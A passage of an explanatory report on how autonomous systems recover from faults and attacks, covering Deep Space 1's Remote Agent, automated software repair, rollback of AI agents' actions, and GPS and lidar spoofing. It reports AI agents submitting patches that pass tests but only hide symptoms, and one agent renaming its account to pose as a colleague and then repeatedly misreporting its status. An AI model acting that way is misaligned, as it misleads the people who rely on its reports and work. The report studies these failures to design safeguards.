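To see why three are too few, suppose computer A has to pass an order to B and C. A sends C "hold", but B reports to C that A's order was "fire". C cannot tell whether A sent conflicting orders or B is misreporting. If B is faulty, C should obey A's order to hold, but if A is faulty, C must make the same choice as B, which has the same problem with the orders reversed. No rule gives the right result in every case.

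A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. If A sends "fire" to B and C but "hold" to D, the three recipients compare messages, and each ends up with two reports of "fire" and one of "hold". All three follow the majority. If A is working and D is faulty, B and C each still have two true reports against at most one false one.

Fewer computers would be enough if they used digital signatures that nobody can forge. B could then show C the order that A had signed, which would expose A's conflicting messages.

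### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA gave an AI program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched the previous October to test new technology. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard et al., 1999) describes the program's main parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule, and an "executive" carried it out. Livingstone, a diagnosis program, compared commands and sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft, worked out what had failed, and recommended a recovery action.

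According to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, if the camera did not respond, the executive would first try a quick remedy, such as turning it off and on again. If that failed, it would ask for a new plan that still met the mission's goals. For more serious problems, it would wait for help from Earth.

Engineers tested this by simulating four faults. The table is based on JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

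| Simulated fault | Remote Agent's response |
|---|---|
| Camera stuck on | Made a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use |
| Electronics unit failed | Reactivated the unit |
| Sensor failed | Identified the sensor, and not the device it measured, as faulty |
| Thruster stuck off | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

All four responses were correct, but the engineers had chosen the faults in advance and had tested Remote Agent on many variations of the planned scenarios. The results are therefore weak evidence of how it would have handled an unexpected situation.

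Within a day, on the morning of 18 May, Remote Agent unexpectedly failed to turn off the spacecraft's engine on schedule. Two parts of the executive had stopped in a *deadlock*, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the underlying mistake in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A program checks for new events, finds none, and goes to sleep until one occurs. If an event occurs between the check and the sleep, the program misses it and may sleep forever. Preventing interruptions between the two steps fixes the problem.

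The deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests, and JPL also mentions about 3,000 runs on Earth without it. If conditions in flight had matched those in the 3,000 runs, the risk would have been below about 0.1% per run, with 95% confidence. But Havelund and colleagues report that nobody had anticipated the conditions in which the deadlock occurred, so the ground tests were a poor guide to the risk in flight.

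Two years earlier, in 1997, the NASA group had found the same kind of mistake in a different part of the executive. They used a *model checker*, a program that examines every possible order of events in a simplified model of the software. Nobody found the matching mistake elsewhere in the code until it stopped the experiment. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and each check took at most 20 seconds.

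People on the ground found the cause by late afternoon and wrote a patch. The project's managers decided not to send it because they thought it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to happen again. Instead, the team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario within about ten hours. The unpatched software ran the scenario on 21 May and met the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives.

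Remote Agent could diagnose faults in the spacecraft, but this fault was in Remote Agent itself. The spacecraft was safe because its design did not depend on the new software. A single command, from the ground or from the ordinary fault protection on board, could shut Remote Agent down completely.

### A robot arm with a false joint reading

A quarter of a century later, spacecraft still rely largely on people to recover from unusual faults. Touma and colleagues note that spacecraft traditionally respond to an anomaly by entering safe mode, and that people on Earth handle unusual problems even for Perseverance, which does part of its daily driving by itself.

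A lander on Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter, would have a limited battery and might be able to contact Earth for only about 40 hours in every 85, so waiting for help from Earth could waste much of the mission. Touma and colleagues built a recovery system for such a mission and tested it with a robot arm at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

During a scooping task, researchers shifted a robotic arm's wrist joint by 30 degrees without changing its reported position. The monitoring software detected that the joint no longer matched its model of the arm and stopped the movement. The system then moved the arm through 38 poses, used a camera to measure the scoop's actual position, and calculated a correction. Recalibration took 31 minutes. The arm then collected and delivered its sample, finishing the whole task in 39 minutes.

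The correction was about 91% accurate, which appears to mean the system estimated the error at roughly 33 degrees instead of 30. On a scoop 20 centimetres long, the remaining error would move the tip by about a centimetre. That was accurate enough for scooping sand but might not be for placing an instrument.

The recovery also needed a little human help. The misalignment was not visible while the arm was at rest, so a person chose to send an extra command to move it, a deliberate test action of the kind described above. Touma and colleagues report similar results from repeated tests but give no success rate, and the faults they introduced were all false joint positions.

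### Recovering from false sensor readings

An attacker who feeds false readings to a sensor creates a harder problem than a broken sensor does, because the machine may have been acting on those readings for some time. The survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) describes a common solution in which the machine keeps a short history of readings and commands. When it detects an attack, it replaces the suspect readings with estimates, which a dedicated recovery controller can use to steer the machine back to safety.

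Suppose a drone is hovering at 40 metres when a spoofer makes it overestimate its altitude, so it starts descending at 3 metres a second. It must not go below 10 metres. Stopping the descent takes two seconds and another 3 metres, so the drone has 27 metres, or nine seconds, in which to detect the attack and prepare a response. If it needs five seconds, it stops at 22 metres, but if it needs ten, it drops to 7 metres, below the limit.

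The drone also has to work out its real height without the false readings. If the attack went unnoticed for five seconds, the height recorded three seconds ago is already wrong, so the drone has to start from a record made before the attack and calculate its current height from the commands it has carried out since. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses this approach, starting from values that the system saves securely at regular intervals. A slow attack can undermine this method by corrupting several saved values before the system detects it.

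Estimates also get worse with time. If the drone's motion sensors misjudge its acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared, the error in its estimated height is 5 metres after 10 seconds and 20 metres after 20 seconds. The drone therefore needs to reach a safe height quickly, even if nothing is directly below it.

Keeping the sensors that still work slows this drift. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) tested a recovery method that ignored all the vehicle's sensors. Without live readings, the controller wrongly treated the vehicle as still below its target height of 10 metres. The paper recommends discarding only the sensors under attack, which makes fault isolation essential. In *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025), the proposed method returned a drone with a false satellite altitude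 to a safe height faster than two earlier methods did. Also using the drone's uncorrupted sensors brought it closer to the middle of the safe range.

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) explains that, under the usual assumptions, no method can reconstruct a system's state if an attacker has corrupted half or more of its sensors. A system with five sensors can therefore tolerate at most two corrupted ones, and a system with four can tolerate only one.

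*A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates an attack in which recovery is too slow. Three linked subsystems had to keep their average temperature above a limit, and an attacker compromised all of them at once. Two had a recovery time of 0.0116 seconds, but the third needed 0.140 seconds, about 12 times as long, and failed to recover. The average temperature fell below the limit even though the other two subsystems had fast enough protection.

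### Programs that repair software

Spare computers do not help with a mistake in a program, because every copy of the program contains it. Somebody or something has to change the code. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' AI systems competed to do this without human help. *SoK*, an analysis of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that the final lasted about 143 hours.

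The systems searched real open-source programs for security flaws, including 63 that the organisers had planted. A typical system looked for an input that made the program crash and traced the cause. It then wrote a patch, rebuilt the program and checked whether the crash still occurred. If the crash persisted, the system tried again.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. Because the totals combine all seven systems, a user with only one should expect fewer flaws found and patched.

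The repair systems were less dependable than these figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the contest. The winning team, Team Atlanta, built most of its lead after that. Another system produced more than 1,200 crash-causing inputs for a single flaw, exhausted its computing resources and crashed. As with Remote Agent, a system that repairs other software needs something outside it that can detect its failure and restart it.

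### Repairing satellites between contacts

A satellite patch also has to arrive while the satellite is in contact with the ground. *SatMend* (2026), by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, describes a method in which AI agents on the ground write repairs for a group of satellites. One satellite serves as a gateway and forwards the repairs to the rest.

The agents first work out whether a program needs new code, a restart or its old settings back. Satellites often run different versions of the same program, so one agent handles related versions together and reuses what it has learned, but tests each version separately. The agent can send each repair as soon as it passes, while work continues on the others. Once the gateway has a complete repair and its instructions, delivery can continue after contact with the ground ends.

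Luo and colleagues tested this on simulated groups of 16 to 64 satellites, with a ten-minute time limit. In most runs, the gateway was reachable from the ground only during the first 90 seconds. The table shows how many of 224 faulty programs each approach restored.

| Approach | Programs restored |
|---|---|
| Restart faulty programs | 18 |
| Follow a fixed table of restarts and restored settings | 36 |
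| Four existing AI repair methods | 40 to 124 |
| SatMend | 192 |

SatMend restored every faulty program in five of the six groups and half of those in the other, which had 64 satellites and a faulty gateway. With identical repairs in one group of 32 satellites, it restored 32 programs when it sent the repairs early and eight when it held back the new code until every version had passed its tests.

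The 224 programs contained only five distinct repair problems, copied across many satellites, so one good patch could restore dozens of programs. The results are strong evidence that SatMend delivers repairs efficiently but much weaker evidence that it can repair a wide range of faults. Luo and colleagues also introduced the faults themselves and had a clear description of what each program should do. When an unexpected fault occurs in orbit, there may be no existing test to check whether a repair is correct.

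### Checking a repair that nobody reviews

Passing tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws from DARPA's contest to two simpler AI agents, then had two people review every patch that passed all the automated tests. Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 flaws, but the reviewers found that 20 of those flaws were patched incorrectly. The other agent produced passing patches for 57 flaws, 26 of which were patched incorrectly.

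Some of these patches hid a symptom. If a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent might limit the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Other patches blocked one route to a crash but left another open, and some changed what the program did. One stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

Both agents used an AI model from February 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the tests would be no better at catching those that remain. A patch that leaks one megabyte of memory an hour on a satellite with 500 megabytes to spare will pass a ten-minute test and crash the satellite's software three weeks later.

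More varied checks help. After patching a program, a system can test it with many random inputs, which is called *fuzzing*, or with several inputs that caused the original crash. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate finalists used such checks or had an AI model review the patches. Accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%. The most accurate system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, but it earned less than a third as many points for patches as the winner, which was 84% accurate. Its strict filters may have rejected some good patches, although technical problems also lowered its score.

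A second check adds more if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Of Claude Code's 53 passing results, 33 (62%) were right. An independent check that caught 80% of the wrong results and rejected none of the right ones would leave 33 right and four wrong, raising the share that were right to 89%. But if the same AI model writes both the patch and the extra test, it may misunderstand the program in the same way both times, and the test may catch far fewer of the wrong results.

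A model checker or a mathematical proof can cover cases that tests miss, as the 1997 analysis of Remote Agent did. But both can confirm only that the code, or a model of it, has the properties someone specified. For example, neither will detect wrong colours at the edge of a picture if nobody specified what those colours should be.

Physical repairs can be easier to check, because the machine can often measure the result. After recalibrating its arm, a lander can compare the scoop's position with a camera image. The camera must be working, and preferably it is not the one that supplied the data for the recalibration.

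A machine can also limit the damage from a bad patch by keeping the old version, installing the new one on a single satellite first, and switching back automatically if that satellite fails its checks. The program that switches versions must be separate from the one being repaired, as SatMend's updater is. However, the other satellites remain broken until the trial ends.

It is sometimes better to leave a known fault in place. As Remote Agent's flight approached, a board of senior team members voted on every proposed change to its code. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten, because there was no longer time to retest the whole system after each change. The team avoided the remaining bugs by restricting what the software would have to do in flight. An unattended machine can avoid a fault in the same way if it has a record of which tasks trigger the fault and can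 manage without those tasks.

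## Undoing the actions of AI agents

Switching back to an old version of a program removes a bad patch, but it doesn't reverse what the patched program did while it was running. This problem often arises with AI agents, because much of their work involves changing files, databases and other people's systems. *Rollback* returns a system to an earlier recorded state, called a *checkpoint*, and can undo some, but not all, of an agent's actions.

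Suppose an agent manages spare parts for a factory. It changes the seal size listed for a pump in the maintenance database from 40 to 45 millimetres, e-mails an outside contractor to fit the new size on Friday, and orders 20 seals at £30 each. It then discovers that it misread the manufacturer's notice and that 40 millimetres was correct.

A saved copy can restore the database entry. Nobody can recall the e-mail, though a correction will help if the contractor reads it before Friday. The order needs a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets one that can't be erased. Here that is a cancellation. If the supplier cancels orders free for an hour and then charges 20%, an agent that notices the mistake after 70 minutes pays £120, which it would have avoided by noticing at 50 minutes. Once the seals have shipped, the supplier may refuse to cancel.

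### What a checkpoint records

An agent keeps its state in several places. Its *context* is the text the AI model works from, including its instructions and the results of earlier steps. Its workspace contains the files it is working on. Programs it has started, such as a database server, also hold data in memory.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that save different parts of this state. LangGraph saves the context and the agent's progress after each step of a task. Cline copies the workspace after file changes and commands, and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B copies an entire virtual computer, including the memory of running programs, whenever the developer's code triggers it. Larger copies take more time and storage. Another tool, Hermes, limits both by keeping at most 20 checkpoints per project and skipping files over 10 megabytes,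 which it cannot restore.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that saves the context and the workspace together. It works as follows:

1. Each time the AI model is about to make a decision, AgentRewind records the context and the files.
2. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it requests a list of up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each.
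3. The agent picks one and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which idea proved wrong and what to try instead.
4. AgentRewind restores the files and the context, and adds the note to the context along with any notes from earlier rewinds.
5. The agent continues from there. The steps before the checkpoint come from a log and do not run again.

AgentRewind does not restore running programs or anything outside the workspace. After a rewind, the parts agent's context would contain no record of the e-mail or the order unless the note mentioned them.

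Agents can be slow to recognise that they are stuck, so *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reviewer to its system, RIR. The reviewer is a separate call to the same AI model that checks the work whenever the agent asks and also every four to eight steps, or sooner if the work looks doubtful. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, RIR finds the stretch of the run that probably contains the error and picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch that is free of the problem. If the parts agent misread the notice at step 3 and edited the database at step 6, returning to step 5 would leave the misreading in its context, while returning to the start would remove it but waste the first two steps.

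RIR's notes cover the goal, what earlier attempts achieved, why the last one failed, and facts about the surroundings that remain true after a rollback, such as "the notice is on page 4". They leave out the agent's current situation, such as "the database lists 45 millimetres", because a rollback can make that information false.

### How well the two systems work

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 software engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 checks hidden from the agent. After each submission, the agent learned only which check had failed first. A run ended when the agent passed every check or failed the same one five times in a row. The table shows the share of assignments completed with two of OpenAI's models.

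| Approach | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62% | 34% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78% | 43% |
| Continue, with an AI monitor that can block actions | 34% | 36% |
| AgentRewind | 88% | 51% |

In one assignment, the agent had to repair a library for reading astronomy files and then build a catalogue without changing six deliberately damaged test files. With the wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote those files. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but they did not match the originals. An agent that started over lost its finished repairs each time and never passed in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent restored the test files by returning to the point before it ran the catalogue program. It kept its repairs and then passed all ten checks.

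The assignments suit rollback because they include many operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, agents completed 74 with AgentRewind and 70 when they continued without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents also received reliable reports of each failure, which unattended agents often lack. Zhuang and colleagues report no token or running costs and set no limit on the length of a run, so it is unclear how much extra work the gains required.

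Yu and colleagues tested RIR on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. The table gives the average success rate across the three.

| Approach | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery (ReAct) | 39% | 63% | 72% |
| Written reflection without rollback (Reflexion) | 44% | 58% | 74% |
| An older rollback method (GA-Rollback) | 41% | 48% | 70% |
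| RIR | 47% | 69% | 77% |

In the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, RIR rolled back about once per task. It made about ten extra calls to the AI model over an average of 42 steps, a moderate amount of extra computation for raising success from 68% to 77%. Nobody has compared RIR and AgentRewind on the same tasks, so these results do not show which is better.

### When recovery makes things worse

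The older rollback method did worse than no recovery with two of the three models, by 15 percentage points with DeepSeek-V3. It rolled back about three times per science experiment, so it may have abandoned work that was going well.

An incomplete rollback can also do harm. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's context but not its files, GPT-5.4 succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 62% when it never rolled back. The agent was working from a description of files that had since changed. When they restored both but left out the note, it succeeded 51% of the time, probably because it repeated mistakes it no longer had a record of.

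Choosing when to intervene may therefore matter as much as choosing how. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which the same recovery step rescued some runs and disrupted others. A program that decided when to use the step raised the success rate.

### Errors that a restore would repeat

Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The original error typically appeared 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the final failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. The agents tried to recover in 34 runs but never fully removed the error. A typical attempt changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

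Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated the mistake. A note like AgentRewind's might help in some of these cases, because it gives the agent a reason to change its plan.

Wang and colleagues judged that other controls would have addressed more of the errors. A separate AI judge that read the evidence the agent had neglected would have addressed 74% of them, and limits and success criteria fixed before the task began would have addressed 67%. Checking beliefs against the actual files or systems would have addressed 43%, and a rule for stopping agents that make no progress would have addressed 40%. For invented facts, refusing to store any claim without a source was usually the most direct control.

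These figures are judgments about what would have helped, because nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. An AI model assigned the labels, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how often people would agree with it. The sample also includes no cases of damage to outside systems, where recovery is hardest.

Wang and colleagues describe another case of such damage, in a simulated company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's own state would not have undone the renaming.

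### Sorting actions before the agent takes them

An agent may have permission to send an e-mail even if no one could undo the result. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action based on how far a mistake can be reversed. The examples in the table come from the parts agent.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes | Look up a seal size | Act |
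| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Edit a database entry after saving the old value | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Order seals from a supplier that accepts cancellations for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Remove a technician's access to the database | Ask each time |
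| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the action or make up for it | E-mail the contractor | Never act without approval |

An action is fully restorable (R1) only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outside person or system has seen or acted on the change. If the contractor's computer reads the database every minute, the wrong seal size stops being fully restorable the first time the computer reads it.

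The agent has to classify an action before taking it, because it must save the old state before making a change, and approval is useless after an e-mail has been sent. Waghmare and Sufi's program treats an edit as restorable from a saved copy only after the system confirms that the copy exists. It puts any tool it does not recognise in class R4 unless a trusted description of the tool supports a lower class.

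Whether an action can be undone is separate from how much harm it does. An agent can switch a hospital's ventilation back on after ten minutes, but the interruption may already have harmed patients.

Assigning the classes is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in class R4. One of the two researchers then reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI model, agreeing with only 75 and choosing a stricter class for 67. The reviewer made some mistakes too, but the drafts may well be too lenient.

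The policy would also interrupt a lot of ordinary work. Waghmare and Sufi applied a version of it to records of 1,209 harmless runs and found that it would have required approval about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that succeeded, only 119 (15%) would have finished without a pause. An agent with nobody to ask would have to stop or skip the action, so its designers have good reason to make more of its actions reversible.

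### Holding back outside effects

An agent can put e-mails and orders in an *outbox*, a queue that holds them until a check approves their release. Suppose the parts agent edits the database at 9.00, writes the e-mail at 9.02 and prepares the order at 9.03. At 9.10, a check against the manufacturer's notice shows that the seal size is wrong. If the outbox holds both messages until 9.15, the agent can delete them and restore the database entry before the mistake leaves the factory.

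Releasing actions in batches also makes it possible to check them together, which can catch payments that are each within the limit but add up to too much. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, a system that checks the combined effect of the queued actions before releasing any of them.

Delaying an action helps only if something finds the mistake before release. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the 95 failed runs, so a longer wait may achieve little without an independent check. Some actions, such as a flood warning, also cannot wait, and sometimes the agent needs a reply before it can continue. The parts agent could ask straight away whether the seals are in stock, because asking commits it to nothing, and leave the order until last.

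Compensating actions are still needed for effects that have already reached the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe another system, Planarian, that records a compensating action for each change to a remote system and runs these actions during a rollback. This works only if a suitable action exists and succeeds. If a rollback needs three compensating actions and each independently has a 95% chance of success, all three succeed about 86% of the time.

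### When an exact restore is unsafe

A restore can reproduce the earlier state exactly and still cause damage, for example by erasing other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested files in which an agent edited one paragraph and somebody later edited another. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later edit in all four tests. A merge that compared the saved file with the later versions removed only the agent's edit each time. When both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged.

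The parts agent can take the same precaution by changing the seal size back to 40 only if the database still lists 45. If an engineer has since entered 42, the agent should leave the entry alone and report the conflict.

Other problems arise because a checkpoint covers only part of what the agent depends on. Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five tools, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run, and looked for mismatches that could affect the outcome.

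| Problem after the restore | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint left something out | The agent has a record of checking a file, but the file is back to an unchecked version | 67% |
| The restored parts come from different times | The conversation dates from after a test, and the files from before the repair it tested | 28% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes someone who has left the company | 11% |
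| A repeated step gives a different result | A new random sample of tests misses a defect that the first sample found | 68% |
| The agent has lost the record of an outside effect | The agent pays an invoice twice | 2% |

These are shares of runs with a potentially important mismatch, which did not necessarily end in harm. Lost records of outside effects were rare mainly because few tasks involved outside services. Copying the whole virtual computer, as E2B does, eliminated the first two problems in these tests but could not restore anything outside it.

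If an agent pays an invoice and crashes before recording the payment, it can pay again once restored because the invoice still appears unpaid. Recording the payment first creates the opposite risk, because a crash may leave a record of a payment that was never made. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 workflows between the two steps. Recovery failed in 90 when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first, so changing the order does not solve the problem.

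A better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets the supplier or bank recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which adding a key to every request cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The system should create the key once for each intended action and store it where a rollback cannot erase it. A key calculated from the request's wording may fail, because the AI model may word a retry differently. If the service does not accept keys, the agent should check whether the first request went through before retrying.

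Rollback can also restore a permission that was already used or withdrawn. If a manager approves one payment and the agent returns to a checkpoint from before it paid, the approval looks unused and the agent could pay again. The system should keep used and withdrawn approvals in a record that rollback does not change, and check that record immediately before each action.

Wu and colleagues recommend saving exact dates and versions instead of references whose meaning changes, which can mislead the agent after a restore. They found 1,357 such references in the agents' saved states, including 222 uses of "now". An agent also needs to recheck important outside facts after a restore, such as whether the people on a mailing list still work for the company.

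A permanent log of outside effects helps with several of these problems. After a rollback, the parts agent can check the log and find that the e-mail and the order have already gone out, so it should send a correction and request a cancellation. If the supplier refuses, the log should keep the order marked as unresolved until someone deals with the unwanted seals.

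## Attacks that turn safety mechanisms against the system

Engineers designed most of the mechanisms described so far to handle random faults. An attacker can look for ways around these mechanisms and can sometimes trigger them on purpose. For example, an automatic stop that protects a bus's passengers after a brake fault could also let an attacker block a street at rush hour.

### Two channels with one weakness

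Suppose a driverless shuttle bus has two channels for detecting obstacles, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle once in a million:

p² = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose both channels get their software updates from the same server. If *q* is the probability that an attacker has used the server to disable both channels by the time an obstacle appears, the chance that both miss it is about

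q + p²

If *q* is one in 10,000, the total is about one in 9,900, roughly 100 times worse than before. A third channel on the same server would cut the random part to one in a billion, but the total would still be about one in 10,000. Moving one of the two channels to a separate server would help much more, because the attacker would then have to break into both servers.

Engineers can measure *p* by testing, but *q* is largely a guess, and it can rise suddenly if somebody publishes a flaw in the server. An attacker can also exploit a channel's ordinary misses. If the one obstacle in 1,000 that the channel misses is always a white object against a white background, an attacker who discovers this can make the channel fail every time.

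In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of an expert seminar, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) warn engineers not to claim that channels are diverse without proof that they differ enough. They consider it an open question how to identify common-cause failures in channels that use machine learning.

### False terrain warnings in airliners

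Airliners share a weakness of this kind because they rely on GPS. It supplies data to at least 16 essential systems, according to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which 950 pilots, controllers and other specialists helped to produce. One is the ground proximity warning system, which tells pilots to pull up if the aircraft seems about to hit the ground. Its newer "look-ahead" function compares the GPS position with a terrain map, so a false position can cause a false warning even at cruising altitude.

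Spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in the first half of 2024 and about 1,500 a day that summer. One air traffic control centre received 2,021 reports of GPS jamming and spoofing in seven months. Controllers had to guide 382 of the aircraft by radar because the crews could not navigate by themselves. The centre also attributed 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs without clearance to spoofing.

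An unnecessary climb at cruising altitude can slow an aircraft towards a stall, and some crews reported that their speed fell rapidly. Any unnecessary climb can also take the aircraft into the path of another. A false terrain warning can weaken the collision avoidance system, which normally orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close but holds back these orders while they respond to a terrain warning.

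OPSGROUP considers the damage to terrain warnings the greatest safety concern. Crews have become suspicious of the warnings and react more slowly, and some switch off the look-ahead function in areas where they expect spoofing. The workgroup found no case in which anyone deliberately targeted a civilian aircraft. Most of the spoofing came from states involved in regional conflicts, so the false warnings were a side effect.

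Interference has continued since then. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* describes false terrain warnings on routes near the Middle East, the Baltic and the Black Sea. The *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports that losses of GPS signal rose from 28 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57 in 2025. These figures count lost signals rather than counterfeit ones, so they do not measure false warnings. IATA also found that receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover from interference, so the effects can last long after an aircraft leaves the area.

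So far, crews have usually coped with GPS interference. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight to Kuopio, Finland, that had to climb again when interference disrupted its approach, but landed on time from another direction. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from the European aviation regulator EASA, points out that the aircraft remains fully controllable. That is reassuring with pilots on board, but an uncrewed aircraft needs software that can recognise the false position and navigate without relying on it.

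The most useful defences do not rely on GPS. IATA recommends a ground-based alarm that compares an aircraft's reported altitude, measured by air pressure, with the minimum safe altitude for the area. OPSGROUP advises crews to keep obeying the older, basic terrain warnings, which use height measured by bouncing radio waves off the ground. Fast detection of interference would also help, but the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lacks the equipment to detect it in real time and investigates only after someone reports it. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites spoofing near Dallas in 2022 that delayed more than 230 departures.

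### Pilots who stopped obeying the alarms

In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when someone triggers safety alarms on purpose. Thirty airline pilots flew a simulator in which the researchers set off false terrain warnings during landing and, on a separate flight, up to ten false collision warnings. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not what kind to expect or when.

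The terrain warning made 20 of the 30 pilots abandon their first landing. On the next approach, one of those 20 abandoned the landing again, 11 switched the warning system off, and eight landed with it on. On the other flight, 26 pilots eventually turned off the collision avoidance system's instructions, typically after four or five false ones. Eleven of them put the system on standby, which stops it detecting other aircraft. Across the two scenarios, pilots switched off the attacked system in 23 of 60 flights (38%).

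The attacker could disrupt flights as long as the pilots obeyed the alarms. Ignoring the alarms largely ended the disruption, but it also removed the pilots' protection against a real collision.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With only 30 pilots, the true share who would abandon the first landing could plausibly be from about half to 80%. Each flew without a real co-pilot, and expecting an attack probably made them quicker to distrust the alarms. All 30 said they would respond to the collision warnings the same way in a real aircraft, although people do not always predict their own behaviour well.

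An unattended machine will respond to every false alarm unless it has a rule for ignoring some, and an attacker can exploit that rule too. If a drone ignores collision warnings after five false ones, an attacker can trigger five so that it ignores real warnings. Having the drone check each warning against a second source, such as its own radar, is safer. Smith and colleagues also suggest listening for unexpected transmissions around airports and comparing messages received at many places, which can reveal that a reported aircraft does not exist.

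The terrain warning in the simulator was the basic kind that OPSGROUP tells crews to obey. It does not depend on GPS, but an attacker can fake it by other means. Having both GPS and a source independent of it is still useful, because an attacker would need two different attacks to fake both.

### Braking for an obstacle that isn't there

False alarms can also stop cars. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes trials in which researchers made a real self-driving vehicle's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, detect an obstacle that did not exist. The vehicle began to stop in every successful attack, and some stops were so abrupt that a vehicle close behind would probably have hit it.

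An attacker can make sensor errors last, but designers of emergency braking usually assume that these errors are brief and unrelated. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) reports simulations in which a false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 42% of motorway runs. Across the simulations, false braking fell by 64% when the car braked only for obstacles that appeared in three consecutive sensor frames.

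Most of the false obstacles that triggered braking on the motorway lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so an attacker who kept one visible for longer might still get past this check. At ten frames a second, waiting for the third frame also delays braking for a real obstacle by 0.2 seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 6 metres.

An attacker can also hide a real obstacle. When Ganiuly and colleagues made the car ahead disappear from the sensor data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27% of motorway runs ended in a collision. Making the car slow down whenever detections became unstable reduced this to 9% and made journeys about 7% longer. However, this defence also lets an attacker slow traffic by disrupting detections.

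### Urgent updates and locked-out rescuers

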